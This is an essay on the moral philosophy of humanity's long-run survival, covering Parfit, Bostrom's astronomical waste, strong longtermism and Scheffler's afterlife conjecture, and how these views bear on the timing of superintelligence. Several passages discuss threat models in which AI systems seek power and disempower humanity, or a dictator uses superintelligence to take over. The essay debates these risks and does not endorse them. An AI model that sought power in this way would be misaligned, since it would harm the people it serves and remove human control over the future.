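# Humanity's long-run survival and the timing of advanced AI

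## Survival, extinction and delay defined

Moral philosophy has a question about whether it matters that humanity lasts for a very long time, and that question has recently become practical. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who disagree about the value of a long future often disagree about how soon anyone should build it. The philosophical question is older than the technology and can be understood without it.

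The usual starting point is a thought experiment about nuclear war from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He took it as plain that the second is worse than the first and the third is worse than the second. He thought most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

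Counted in deaths, this looks wrong. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99 percent takes 7.92 billion lives, and killing the rest takes 80 million more. But those 80 million are the only people left who could have descendants. The Earth, Parfit noted, will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. (The arithmetic holds up: ten thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.9 seconds.)

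So a war that kills everyone causes two kinds of loss. The living lose their lives, and nearly all of that loss has already happened once 99 percent of people have died. Humanity loses its future only when the last survivors die. Jeff McMahan (1986) distinguished the two in an essay on nuclear deterrence comparing nuclear war with Soviet domination. He considered the interests of existing people everywhere, then made a separate case about future generations, which assumed that ensuring their existence is of the utmost moral importance.

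Parfit's comparison also assumes, though he doesn't say so on that page, that the surviving 1 percent would recover. If they would not, much of the future is already lost when 99 percent of people die, and the difference between that and everyone dying is smaller. How much smaller depends on what was supposed to survive.

### What might persist

Parfit expected two groups to share his verdict. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total happiness, would regret the happiness that extinction prevents. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. For them, extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which he believed many people had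 studied systematically only since about 1960.

Suppose the survivors of the war that kills 99 percent of people live on as scattered farmers for a million years, fairly content, but never again prove a theorem or write a symphony. The biological species has survived. A utilitarian could count that time as a real gain over extinction, though a smaller one than a large and rich population would have brought. Someone who cares about ideal goods, such as science and art, would see little value in those years.

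Hoping that a civilization and its projects survive is different from hoping that a species does. A civilization needs records, institutions and people who take up unfinished work, but it does not obviously need *Homo sapiens*. Descendants who had altered their own biology past recognition could still do mathematics or argue about justice. This possibility is hard to avoid on Parfit's timescale. Mammals have existed for roughly 200 million years, so a hope that spans a billion years can hardly be for the survival of one mammal species.

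A still broader definition of survival covers any line of minds that descends from ours, whatever those minds are made of and whatever they care about. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses a phrase of about this breadth, "Earth-originating intelligent life". The phrase could include AI successors, which are AI systems that replace humans as the main agents of civilization. If such systems spread through the galaxy with no interest in anything humans had valued, minds descended from ours would have survived even though the human species and its projects had ended.

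Persistence, as something that may matter morally, is the continued existence of humanity, or of descendants who carry on its projects, over thousands of years or more. Descendants very unlike present humans qualify if they continue some of those projects. Extinction is the death of all humans with no descendants left. People disagree about whether AI successors could ever count as descendants, and these definitions do not settle the question.

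Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. If the contented farmers could never rebuild, they would have been through an existential catastrophe without going extinct. So would a humanity that lived forever under a tyranny nobody could overthrow. The loss must be permanent. A war that killed 99 percent of people and set civilization back two thousand years would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered, because two thousand years is very little out of a billion.

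### Worse for whom?

Parfit's claim about the last 1 percent assumes that an outcome can be worse even if nobody is left to suffer from it. This fits the impersonal view, which holds that an outcome is better if it contains more good, no matter who enjoys it, including people whose existence depends on what others do. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone.

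Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, describes a case that tests the difference more cleanly than nuclear war, which is terrible for its victims on either view. He imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, lives for a thousand years and dies, and human history ends.

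On a strict person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong. Everyone alive got the long life they chose, and the outcome is not worse for the people who might have been born, because they never existed. No one acted wrongly either, if an act that is worse for no one cannot be wrong. On the impersonal view, everything that later people might have enjoyed and done must be weighed against those very long lives, and the ending is a great loss if the later lives would have been good. Parfit thought the ending would probably be very much worse than a continued history. He called the strict principles "deeply mistaken", but granted that they are not obviously so.

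One of his arguments against them uses the case of Clare, who can conceive now and have a child whom a disease will kill at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now is not worse for the child she has, whose life is well worth living and who would otherwise never have existed. The strict principles therefore imply that she does nothing wrong by conceiving now. Parfit had named this the Non-Identity Problem.

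The case is a serious objection to the strict principles, but it shows less about extinction, because Clare has one child either way, while extinction involves a choice between some people and none. Parfit accepted that someone could think that if more people are going to exist, it is better for them to be the ones with better lives, yet doubt that adding people makes the world better in itself. A reader can therefore agree with him about Clare without agreeing with him about the last 1 percent.

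"Person-affecting" also covers more than the strict view that only people now alive count, though the label usually means that in the debate about superintelligence. By 2017 Parfit regarded his earlier appeal to purely impersonal principles as a bad mistake, and he was trying to replace them with what he called wide person-affecting principles. The Non-Identity Problem helps to explain the narrower usage. Slight changes in parents' lives alter which children they conceive, and the effects spread until, in the further future, quite different sets of people would exist depending on which choice was made. The choice between building superintelligence in 2030 and in 2130 would surely be large enough to have this effect. People born long after the decision would mostly owe their existence to it, so if their lives are worth living, they cannot complain about the date. That leaves a strict person-affecting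 view with only the people already alive to consider.

### What waiting costs and what it buys

Transition risk is the chance that building superintelligence leads to existential catastrophe. Humanity would face this risk once, when someone builds superintelligence, and safety research before then may reduce it.

Background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, while superintelligence has not been built. A risk of 0.1 percent a year, chosen only for illustration, accumulates to about 1 percent over ten years and about 18 percent over two hundred.

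Background mortality is the yearly chance that a person now alive dies of ordinary causes. Bostrom gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population.

A hypothetical case shows how these quantities can lead the two views to different conclusions. Suppose transition risk is 20 percent today, and ten years of safety work would reduce it to 12 percent. Suppose also that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and background mortality is 1 percent a year, rounded up because the people now alive are getting older. If developers build now, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving. If they wait ten years, humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving the decade and then an 88 percent chance of surviving the transition, or about 87 percent overall. Waiting is therefore clearly better on the impersonal view.

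A person now alive must also survive the decade of waiting. At a 1 percent risk of death each year, the chance of doing so is about 90 percent, and multiplying that by 87 percent gives just under 79 percent. Although everyone in this example agrees on the facts, waiting slightly lowers that person's chance of living through the transition to advanced AI.

This crude calculation leaves out the value of the ordinary years people would live while they waited, and it treats a safe arrival as equally good whenever it comes. It also holds background risk constant, but under the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will fall very low if humanity survives this period. The 12 percent is a guess about what safety research can do, and it is the figure specialists agree on least.

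### Soon, after years, or after generations

One option is to build superintelligence within the next few years, with at most a short pause for safety. Bostrom defends a version of this for the sake of people now alive.

A delay can also last years, long enough for research and institutions to catch up but short enough that most people now alive would see the result. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

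The remaining option is to leave the decision to later generations, who may be wiser. Bostrom rounds average remaining life expectancy worldwide to 40 years, so nearly everyone who agreed to a delay of a century or more would die before it ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They want a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom takes them to favour building superintelligence eventually. For the first hundred years, a permanent ban would look much like a long delay. But a delay lets later generations choose whether to build superintelligence, while a permanent ban, if it holds, gives up whatever superintelligence might have done to protect a long future.

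In late 2026, developers are already making this choice in small ways. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage to the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei still considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*,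 answered that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

A person's view of the far future does not determine when they want superintelligence to arrive. Someone who values the next billion years may want it soon, because every year without it adds background risk, but someone who cares only about people alive today may want a delay if transition risk is high and falling fast. Whether humanity's persistence is a moral priority is therefore a separate question from whether it favours waiting.

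## The case from the number of future lives

The best-known argument that humanity's survival matters rests on multiplying the number of people who could live in the future by a change in the probability that they get to live. The result is a number of expected lives. For example, a one in ten chance of saving fifty people saves five expected lives. If the future could contain enough people, raising that probability by a tiny amount is worth more than almost anything else a person or a government could do.

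The argument has three premises. The first is that a good life counts for the same amount whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, adds that value accumulates, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. The second premise is that the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now. The third is that people today can change the probability that this future happens.

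Someone with a strict person-affecting view will already have rejected the first premise. Another way to reject it is to discount the future, as investors do with money. If lives are discounted at just 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the far future has almost no weight. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede that even a modest discount rate of this kind defeats the argument, but they say almost no moral philosophers accept one. Economists are more divided. In a survey the paper cites, 38 percent of specialists on discounting agreed that the rate should be zero.

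### What a second of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the number of possible future lives by considering the energy that is now going unused. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. A civilization with very advanced technology could use it to support people, so each year that space remains unsettled means the loss of lives that this energy could have supported.

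Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). He assumes that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so this is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which he rounds to 10²⁹.

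Many readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, or that anyone could build such computers. Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate that counts only biological humans and assumes ten billion around an average star. On that estimate, 10²³ people could be alive at a time, and every second of delay loses more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety before speed when developing technology. Speed still matters, because bringing space settlement forward by one second would add many times more lives than there have been people in all of history. But even a century's delay would take away only a minute fraction of a future that lasts billions of years, while an existential catastrophe would take away all or most of it.

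Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The paper does not derive this figure, but a derivation is simple. Suppose the usable future lasts T years, produces value at a steady rate, and has a probability P of happening. A delay of D years loses a share D/T of the value, but only if humanity gets there, so the expected loss is P × D/T. Raising P by one percentage point gains 0.01 of the value. The gain equals the loss when D = 0.01 × T/P. With T at one billion years, D is ten million years if P is close to 1, and longer if P is lower. Bostrom's figure therefore fits a future of a billion years or a little more, which is a cautious assumption given that he measures the lifespan of galaxies in billions of years.

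Delay also means losing galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries more of them permanently out of reach every year. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the relative loss at "about one part in five billion" a year. At that rate, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would make up for about fifty million years of delay, five times Bostrom's figure.

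These numbers count only the starlight and galaxies that a delay wastes. They leave out background risk, so they are not recommended waiting times. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk justifies only about ten years of waiting. Background risk at that level destroys roughly five million times as much expected value each year as the loss of Ord's receding galaxies. So on the impersonal view, nearly all of the loss from waiting to build superintelligence comes from background risk.

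The number of future lives doesn't affect whether it is better to build advanced AI now or in ten years. If all goes well, both choices lead to almost the same vast future, so its size multiplies the value of both equally. Whether that future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵², the better date is the one with the higher overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The size matters when someone has to weigh survival against a different good, such as treating people who are ill today.

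On a person-affecting view, Bostrom's answer was less clear-cut. If nobody now alive will see space settled, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster he considered similar in scale to world poverty and disease. But he thought it overconfident to give less than a 1 percent chance to breakthroughs that would let some of them live to enjoy it. Those people would gain enormously from living that long, so speed matters as well as safety.

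The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted since 2003. According to the online reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, or expands badly, rather than the loss from expanding late.

### From a rule of thumb to strong longtermism

Ten years later, Bostrom estimated the value of small reductions in existential risk. If Earth alone sustains a billion people at a time for Parfit's billion years, and each lives about a century, the total is 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10⁸ expected lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. If future minds mostly run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives.

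He then gave the larger figure only a 1 percent chance of being right and asked what it would be worth to reduce risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. His answer was a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰, so the printed figure is ten billion times too low. The correct number supports his conclusion even more strongly, but it is a little uncomfortable that an error this large makes no difference to it.

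Bostrom used these calculations to derive a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for impersonal altruism and accepts that there are other moral ends. The rule treats all OK outcomes as equal, although some philosophers think the quality of the future matters more than whether humanity survives. In a footnote, he sets aside infinite values and extremely small probabilities as unresolved problems.

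Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism, the thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. More exactly, in the most important decisions that people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count everything from about a hundred years from now as the far future. They make this claim about how a society or a philanthropist spends money and how someone chooses a career, but not about every choice.

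Greaves and MacAskill argue that people may be able to affect the far future predictably by changing the chance that the world enters a persistent state, a condition that lasts for an extremely long time once entered. Extinction is the clearest example. If people can make a bad persistent state less likely, the benefit doesn't fade. This is their answer to the objection that the effects of an action fade with time, so that nothing anyone does now makes a predictable difference in ten thousand years.

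"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses three estimates of how many people the future will hold. The restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, or ten billion people a century for a million years on Earth. The low estimate is 10¹⁸ and the main one is 10²⁴. These are averages weighted by probability, so even a small chance of a very large population can raise them greatly. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, but a 1 percent chance of a trillion people a century for a hundred million years raises it to at least 10¹⁶, a hundred times the restricted estimate.

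Their benchmark is antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of how many lives, or the equivalent in value, $100 would save in expectation if spent in other ways.

| Use of $100 | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Main estimate (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
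| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing the risk from superintelligence | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the low and main estimates, everything in the table saves more lives per dollar than bednets. On the restricted estimate, only the work on superintelligence does. (NASA's earlier asteroid survey, which began in 1996, would also have done so, at 0.05 lives per $100, but it can't be funded again.) The restricted estimate is the only one of the three that doesn't assume space settlement or digital minds, so the cautious version of the argument depends heavily on the figure for superintelligence work.

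That row is also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence behind it. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1 percent, when experts tended to say 1 to 10 percent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and $100 has a one in a trillion chance. They made the estimate when, by their count, only one major foundation focused on the problem, spending under $30 million a year. They also expect each further dollar to achieve less as spending grows, so the estimate does not apply unchanged to a better-funded field.

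David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a leading reason for expecting such a catastrophe. The argument is that AI systems with almost any goal would find power useful, and so would seek it until they had disempowered humanity. Thorstad replies that many people find money useful but very few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too. He also points out that language models understand ordinary morality rather well. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. He separately objects that continuing risk would make the expected future far shorter.

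A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave when acting on its own. Even if Thorstad's argument succeeds completely, it shows only that the case for catastrophic power-seeking is unproven, not that the probability is negligible. On the restricted estimate, the figure for superintelligence is 4,000 times the figure for bednets. If only the probability changed, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be below one in four million to close that gap. Greaves and MacAskill also describe a danger that doesn't need power-seeking machines, in which a dictator could use superintelligence to take over the world and then lock in his ideology.

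This last example broadens the argument's appeal to include people who see no loss in the absence of future people. They may see no value in preventing extinction, but if a large population will exist either way, they may well care whether it lives under a permanent tyranny.

Greaves and MacAskill extend the thesis from what is best to what people ought to do. Under their principle, people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral prohibition forbids it. They compare this with wartime, when people accept limits on ordinary freedoms such as consuming luxuries. They deny that the principle would excuse atrocities for the sake of the long term, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar good.

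Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. Accepting that case commits a person to what they call minimal longtermism, but not to the view that the far future should guide decisions generally.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose you can save a thousand lives for certain, or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly fail, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that we should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

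One reply, which Greaves and MacAskill take from work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that the alternative is also bad. Someone who is sure to get a fairly large benefit is offered a swap that lowers the probability very slightly and makes the prize much larger. Most people would accept, but after enough such swaps they would have a minute chance of an astronomical prize. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the original benefit must refuse one of the swaps. At that step, no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they show that it causes other problems, such as making your choice depend on facts about distant places that it can't affect.

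This is a real cost, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is right. Someone could decide that refusing one of the swaps is less absurd than letting the thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill say the question cannot be settled with confidence yet, and they conclude only tentatively that their argument still holds.

They also reply that the chances in question are not especially small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks a cyclist fanatical for wearing a helmet. By their figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. For a person who gives $10,000, the chance is one in ten billion, which they admit has no everyday comparison.

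More recent work also discusses that difference between societies and individuals. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. They wrote it for the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). The volume's abstract describes longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". This view is weaker than strong longtermism, and someone who refuses to gamble on tiny chances can still accept it.

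The comparison with the helmet also covers only the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe, while the larger estimates depend on a second uncertainty, how big the future would then be. The low estimate, for instance, follows from giving a one in a billion chance to humanity settling the solar system and no chance to anything larger. Someone who reached it that way would be relying on a combined chance of one in 100,000 times one in a billion, or one in a hundred trillion. Someone who gives settlement of the solar system a 1 percent chance would be relying on one in ten million, which is not so far from the cyclist's chance, and would arrive at an expected future even larger than the main estimate.

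Much of the charge of fanaticism depends on how likely space settlement is. Greaves and MacAskill think it overconfident to be nearly certain that it won't happen, since no known scientific obstacle rules it out. That seems right, but we can't tell from this whether the chance is 1 percent or one in a million.

### Acting without knowing the effects

The objection from cluelessness is that nobody can foresee how an action today will affect people thousands of years from now. In its simplest form, it applies to every action, since even a trip to the shops delays a few strangers, and such delays eventually alter who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these effects give no reason to go or to stay at home, so they cancel out in expectation. Work to reduce a particular risk is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to insist that such work is no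 more likely to succeed than to backfire.

Greaves and MacAskill's own example of a medieval longtermist is harder to answer. Such a person might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever thinking of the benefits of science. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill respond that a rational person can only use the evidence they have and should leave some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. If there are better options that everyone has missed, the best achievable good is even greater than they estimate.

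This argument deals with missed opportunities better than with mistakes. The medieval longtermist failed to fund science, but he also did harm while believing he was helping, and a vast future multiplies harm as readily as benefit. Bostrom holds that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved, and he leaves open whether that effect would be good or bad. If the direction is unclear for something so plainly good, it may also be unclear for a safety programme with political side effects. It is probably clearer for finding asteroids, but the case for that in the table depends on the larger estimates of the number of future lives.

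Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with the further worry that the probabilities are arbitrary. But they calculate that a sceptic would have to assume 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a proportional reduction of only 0.001 percent in that chance from $1 billion of spending. On those assumptions, $100 of this spending saves only 0.001 lives, fewer than $100 spent on bednets. They call that combination unreasonable.

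Some philosophers would answer that, with so little evidence, a person should consider a range of probabilities rather than settle on one. If bednets do more good at one end of the range and AI safety does more at the other, neither is definitely better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would be that wide, though they admit they are less sure of this than of their reply about single probabilities. Nobody has measured these numbers, so the dispute is a matter of judgement. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with fanaticism and the cost-effectiveness figures.

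Uncertainty about which measures would help may also be a reason to pay for research to find out, or to invest money for later people to use when they know more. Strong longtermism would fail for lack of effective options only if every present option had a negligible effect on the far future and it were nearly certain that no better one would turn up. An investment fund relies on later governments using the money well, but Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 90 percent chance of misuse over the next century comes to only about 2 percent a year, and they expect investment returns to be higher than that.

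## Reasons to want humanity to last that do not count future lives

The calculations with 10¹⁶ or 10²⁴ future lives won't persuade someone who sees no value in creating extra happy people. Such a person can still be horrified by extinction, and the deaths it involves don't fully explain why. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and early. The difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, other people will outlive them. Several writers have tried to explain why that matters without adding up those later lives.

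### Life before the end of the world

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. To find out how much this matters to people, he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

Scheffler thinks most people would be dismayed to learn that humanity would soon end, even if they wouldn't live to see it, and that many of their projects would seem less worth doing. Few would be indifferent because they'd already be dead, and few would weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and oppression. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. People understandably give up on a goal they can't reach, but Scheffler is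 more interested in why the work would become pointless if everyone else were going to die soon, when researchers now work happily towards a cure they expect to come after their own deaths.

The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which is enough to explain the horror. Scheffler removes that factor by borrowing the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and the last recorded birth was more than 25 years ago. Nobody has to die early in this scenario, because humanity ends when the last generation grows old.

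In the novel, suicides increase and most of the survivors sink into boredom and depression. Even sex loses its appeal, so the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in case fertility returns. The main character, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but he rarely feels pleasure, and when he does, he can hardly tell it from pain.

Scheffler's argument depends only on what he calls the afterlife conjecture, which is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He assumes this rather than proving it, and he allows for exceptions. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever. Friendship probably would too, although friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and those might fade. He also thinks that reading a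 novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding, because people may think of a human life as part of a longer history.

Everyone now alive will die before very long, and governments do not treat this as an emergency. The infertile world differs only in that no new people will be born, yet its inhabitants regard this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we can go on valuing things while knowing that we will die, but not while knowing that humanity will soon end. He considers a selfish explanation for their alarm, that the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age. But he finds it incredible that they would face the end calmly if someone guaranteed their comfort, perhaps by supplying robot carers.

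Susan Wolf disputes the conjecture in her commentary in *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures. She accepts that the news would be unsettling at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things, learn, and help each other. Gray (2017) likewise argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive in both scenarios.

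Wolf's objection is mainly about how people ought to react, while the conjecture is about how they would react. Scheffler recognizes this difference. If people stopped caring about their activities, he would treat this as evidence that they believe value depends on humanity having a future, not as proof that the activities had lost their value. To support this, he imagines a drug that would give the last generation a false belief that humanity will continue. He thinks most people would not consider the drug as good as a real future, so they must think the facts matter as well as their confidence. He admits that they could be mistaken. In his view they are surely right about cancer research, but he is less certain about a historian who loses interest in Bulgarian military history. Wolf's objection seems strong in the historian's case, since an account of a battle remains just as true when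 few readers are left.

The comparison with our own survival is more doubtful. The philosopher Mark Johnston, in a review for Boston Review, objects that a condition for valuing other things need not matter more than those things do. Nobody could have valued anything without the Big Bang, but nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler partly anticipated this objection. He says that humanity's survival, unlike the oxygen we breathe, also matters to us in its own right, and that we would see its end as a reason for other things to matter less. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that future strangers matter more to us than the people we love.

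Johnston proposes a fairer test. Everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. If you save them, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have all died natural deaths. It is much less obvious here that people would sacrifice their friends for future strangers. Johnston notes that this test is also flawed, because the future people vastly outnumber your friends, so a little general benevolence might be enough to favor them. He also suggests another reason we are calm about the eventual death of everyone now alive, which is that we have learned to love people as mortals but don't think of the species as having a familiar lifespan. Avram Hiller also argues that the comparison rests on a fallacy.

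Scheffler's case for persistence needs only the claim that humanity's future matters a good deal to people now, which is more modest than the comparison.

### Four reasons to care

In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) draws four kinds of reason from this claim. People have reasons of interest because many of the activities that make their lives worthwhile, such as science or political reform, get part of their value from a future in which others benefit. They have reasons of love because many of them love humanity and would grieve at its end, much as they would for a person. Reasons of valuation come from everything else they value. Valuing singing, friendship or jokes partly means wanting them to continue, which they can't do without people. There are also reasons of reciprocity, because future people depend on us for their existence and living conditions, while we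 depend on them for the value of much that we do.

Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue in conditions that allow people to flourish, which could happen with either one billion or ten billion people alive at a time. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in their review *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, suspect that he still relies on a ranking of outcomes, since he must rank a world where humans flourish above one without them. But this ranking is much less detailed than the one a utilitarian needs, and it avoids the puzzles about how many people there should be.

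Greaves, in her review of the same book, doubts that Scheffler has found a real alternative to the utilitarian account. If reasons of interest concern only our own good, they are independent of that account, but she finds them somewhat grotesque, because part of the reason to protect the happiness of quadrillions of people would be that we feel better about our own everyday lives. Scheffler rejects this reading, and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to reasons of love and valuation, which seem to describe what people care about without giving them a reason to care. Someone who asks why they should worry about future generations can also ask why they should love humanity. If the answer is that humanity's future is good, it is the same answer utilitarians already give.

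Her objection shows that Scheffler has little to offer people who don't already care, but it is less successful against those who do. On his account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, so valuing is more than a feeling and can be mistaken. Something can also be worth loving even if it isn't worth creating more of it. Parents who think their child is worth loving needn't conclude that they should have as many children as possible.

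### Humanity as something worth preserving

Johann Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain humanity into the future. He locates this value in what is distinctive about human beings, such as their capacity for moral reasoning and their ability to create and appreciate art and science.

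Endangered species show how valuing humanity for its own sake differs from counting lives. Many people think it would be a loss if tigers died out, apart from any suffering. They may support a breeding programme, but they don't think a world with ten million tigers is a hundred times as good as one with a hundred thousand. Numbers matter because a species needs enough members to be safe. Someone who values humanity in this way wants a population large enough to survive and to carry on its art and science. Beyond that, this value gives no reason to add another billion people.

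Mogensen groups Frick with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought people should preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. Suppose you can gain something worth 5 units without destroying anything, or gain something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Someone who wants only to maximize value is indifferent, because either choice adds a net 5 units. Cohen would prefer the first, because the second destroys something valuable.

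Frick also discusses a difficulty for the intuition of neutrality, the view that extra happy people don't make the world better. John Broome has objected that this neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out harms. Adding a happy person can't be exactly as good as adding nobody, because then adding a slightly happier person would also be exactly as good as adding nobody, yet adding the happier person is better. So "neutral" has to mean that neither outcome is better and that they aren't exactly equal either. But then a policy that adds a happy person and slightly harms someone already alive may also be neither better nor worse, even though it combines a neutral change with a bad one. Extinction prevents so many future lives that, on this view, even the deaths of everyone alive might not make it worse than survival.

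Counting humanity's final value as one more good in the total may not help, because a greedy neutrality could cancel out that value too. The position is safer if final value gives people a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on first ranking whole outcomes.

Thirty years before Scheffler, the journalist Jonathan Schell reached a similar position while thinking about nuclear war. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he borrowed Hannah Arendt's idea of a common world, made up of the institutions, works and memories that people enter at birth and leave behind at death. This world remains when one person dies, and others in it can remember that person. Extinction destroys the common world too, so Schell called it a second death, on top of the deaths of individuals. He didn't think people who never exist could suffer from this. In his view, the loss falls on the living, who marry, make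 art and take part in politics as members of a community that includes the dead and the unborn. Meijers and Wolters complain that Scheffler's books almost entirely ignore earlier work on their central question.

Schell went further than Scheffler in thinking that the mere threat of extinction was already undermining these activities. More than forty years later, nuclear weapons still exist, and people still marry and write novels. This suggests that an uncertain threat does much less damage than the certain extinction in Scheffler's scenarios.

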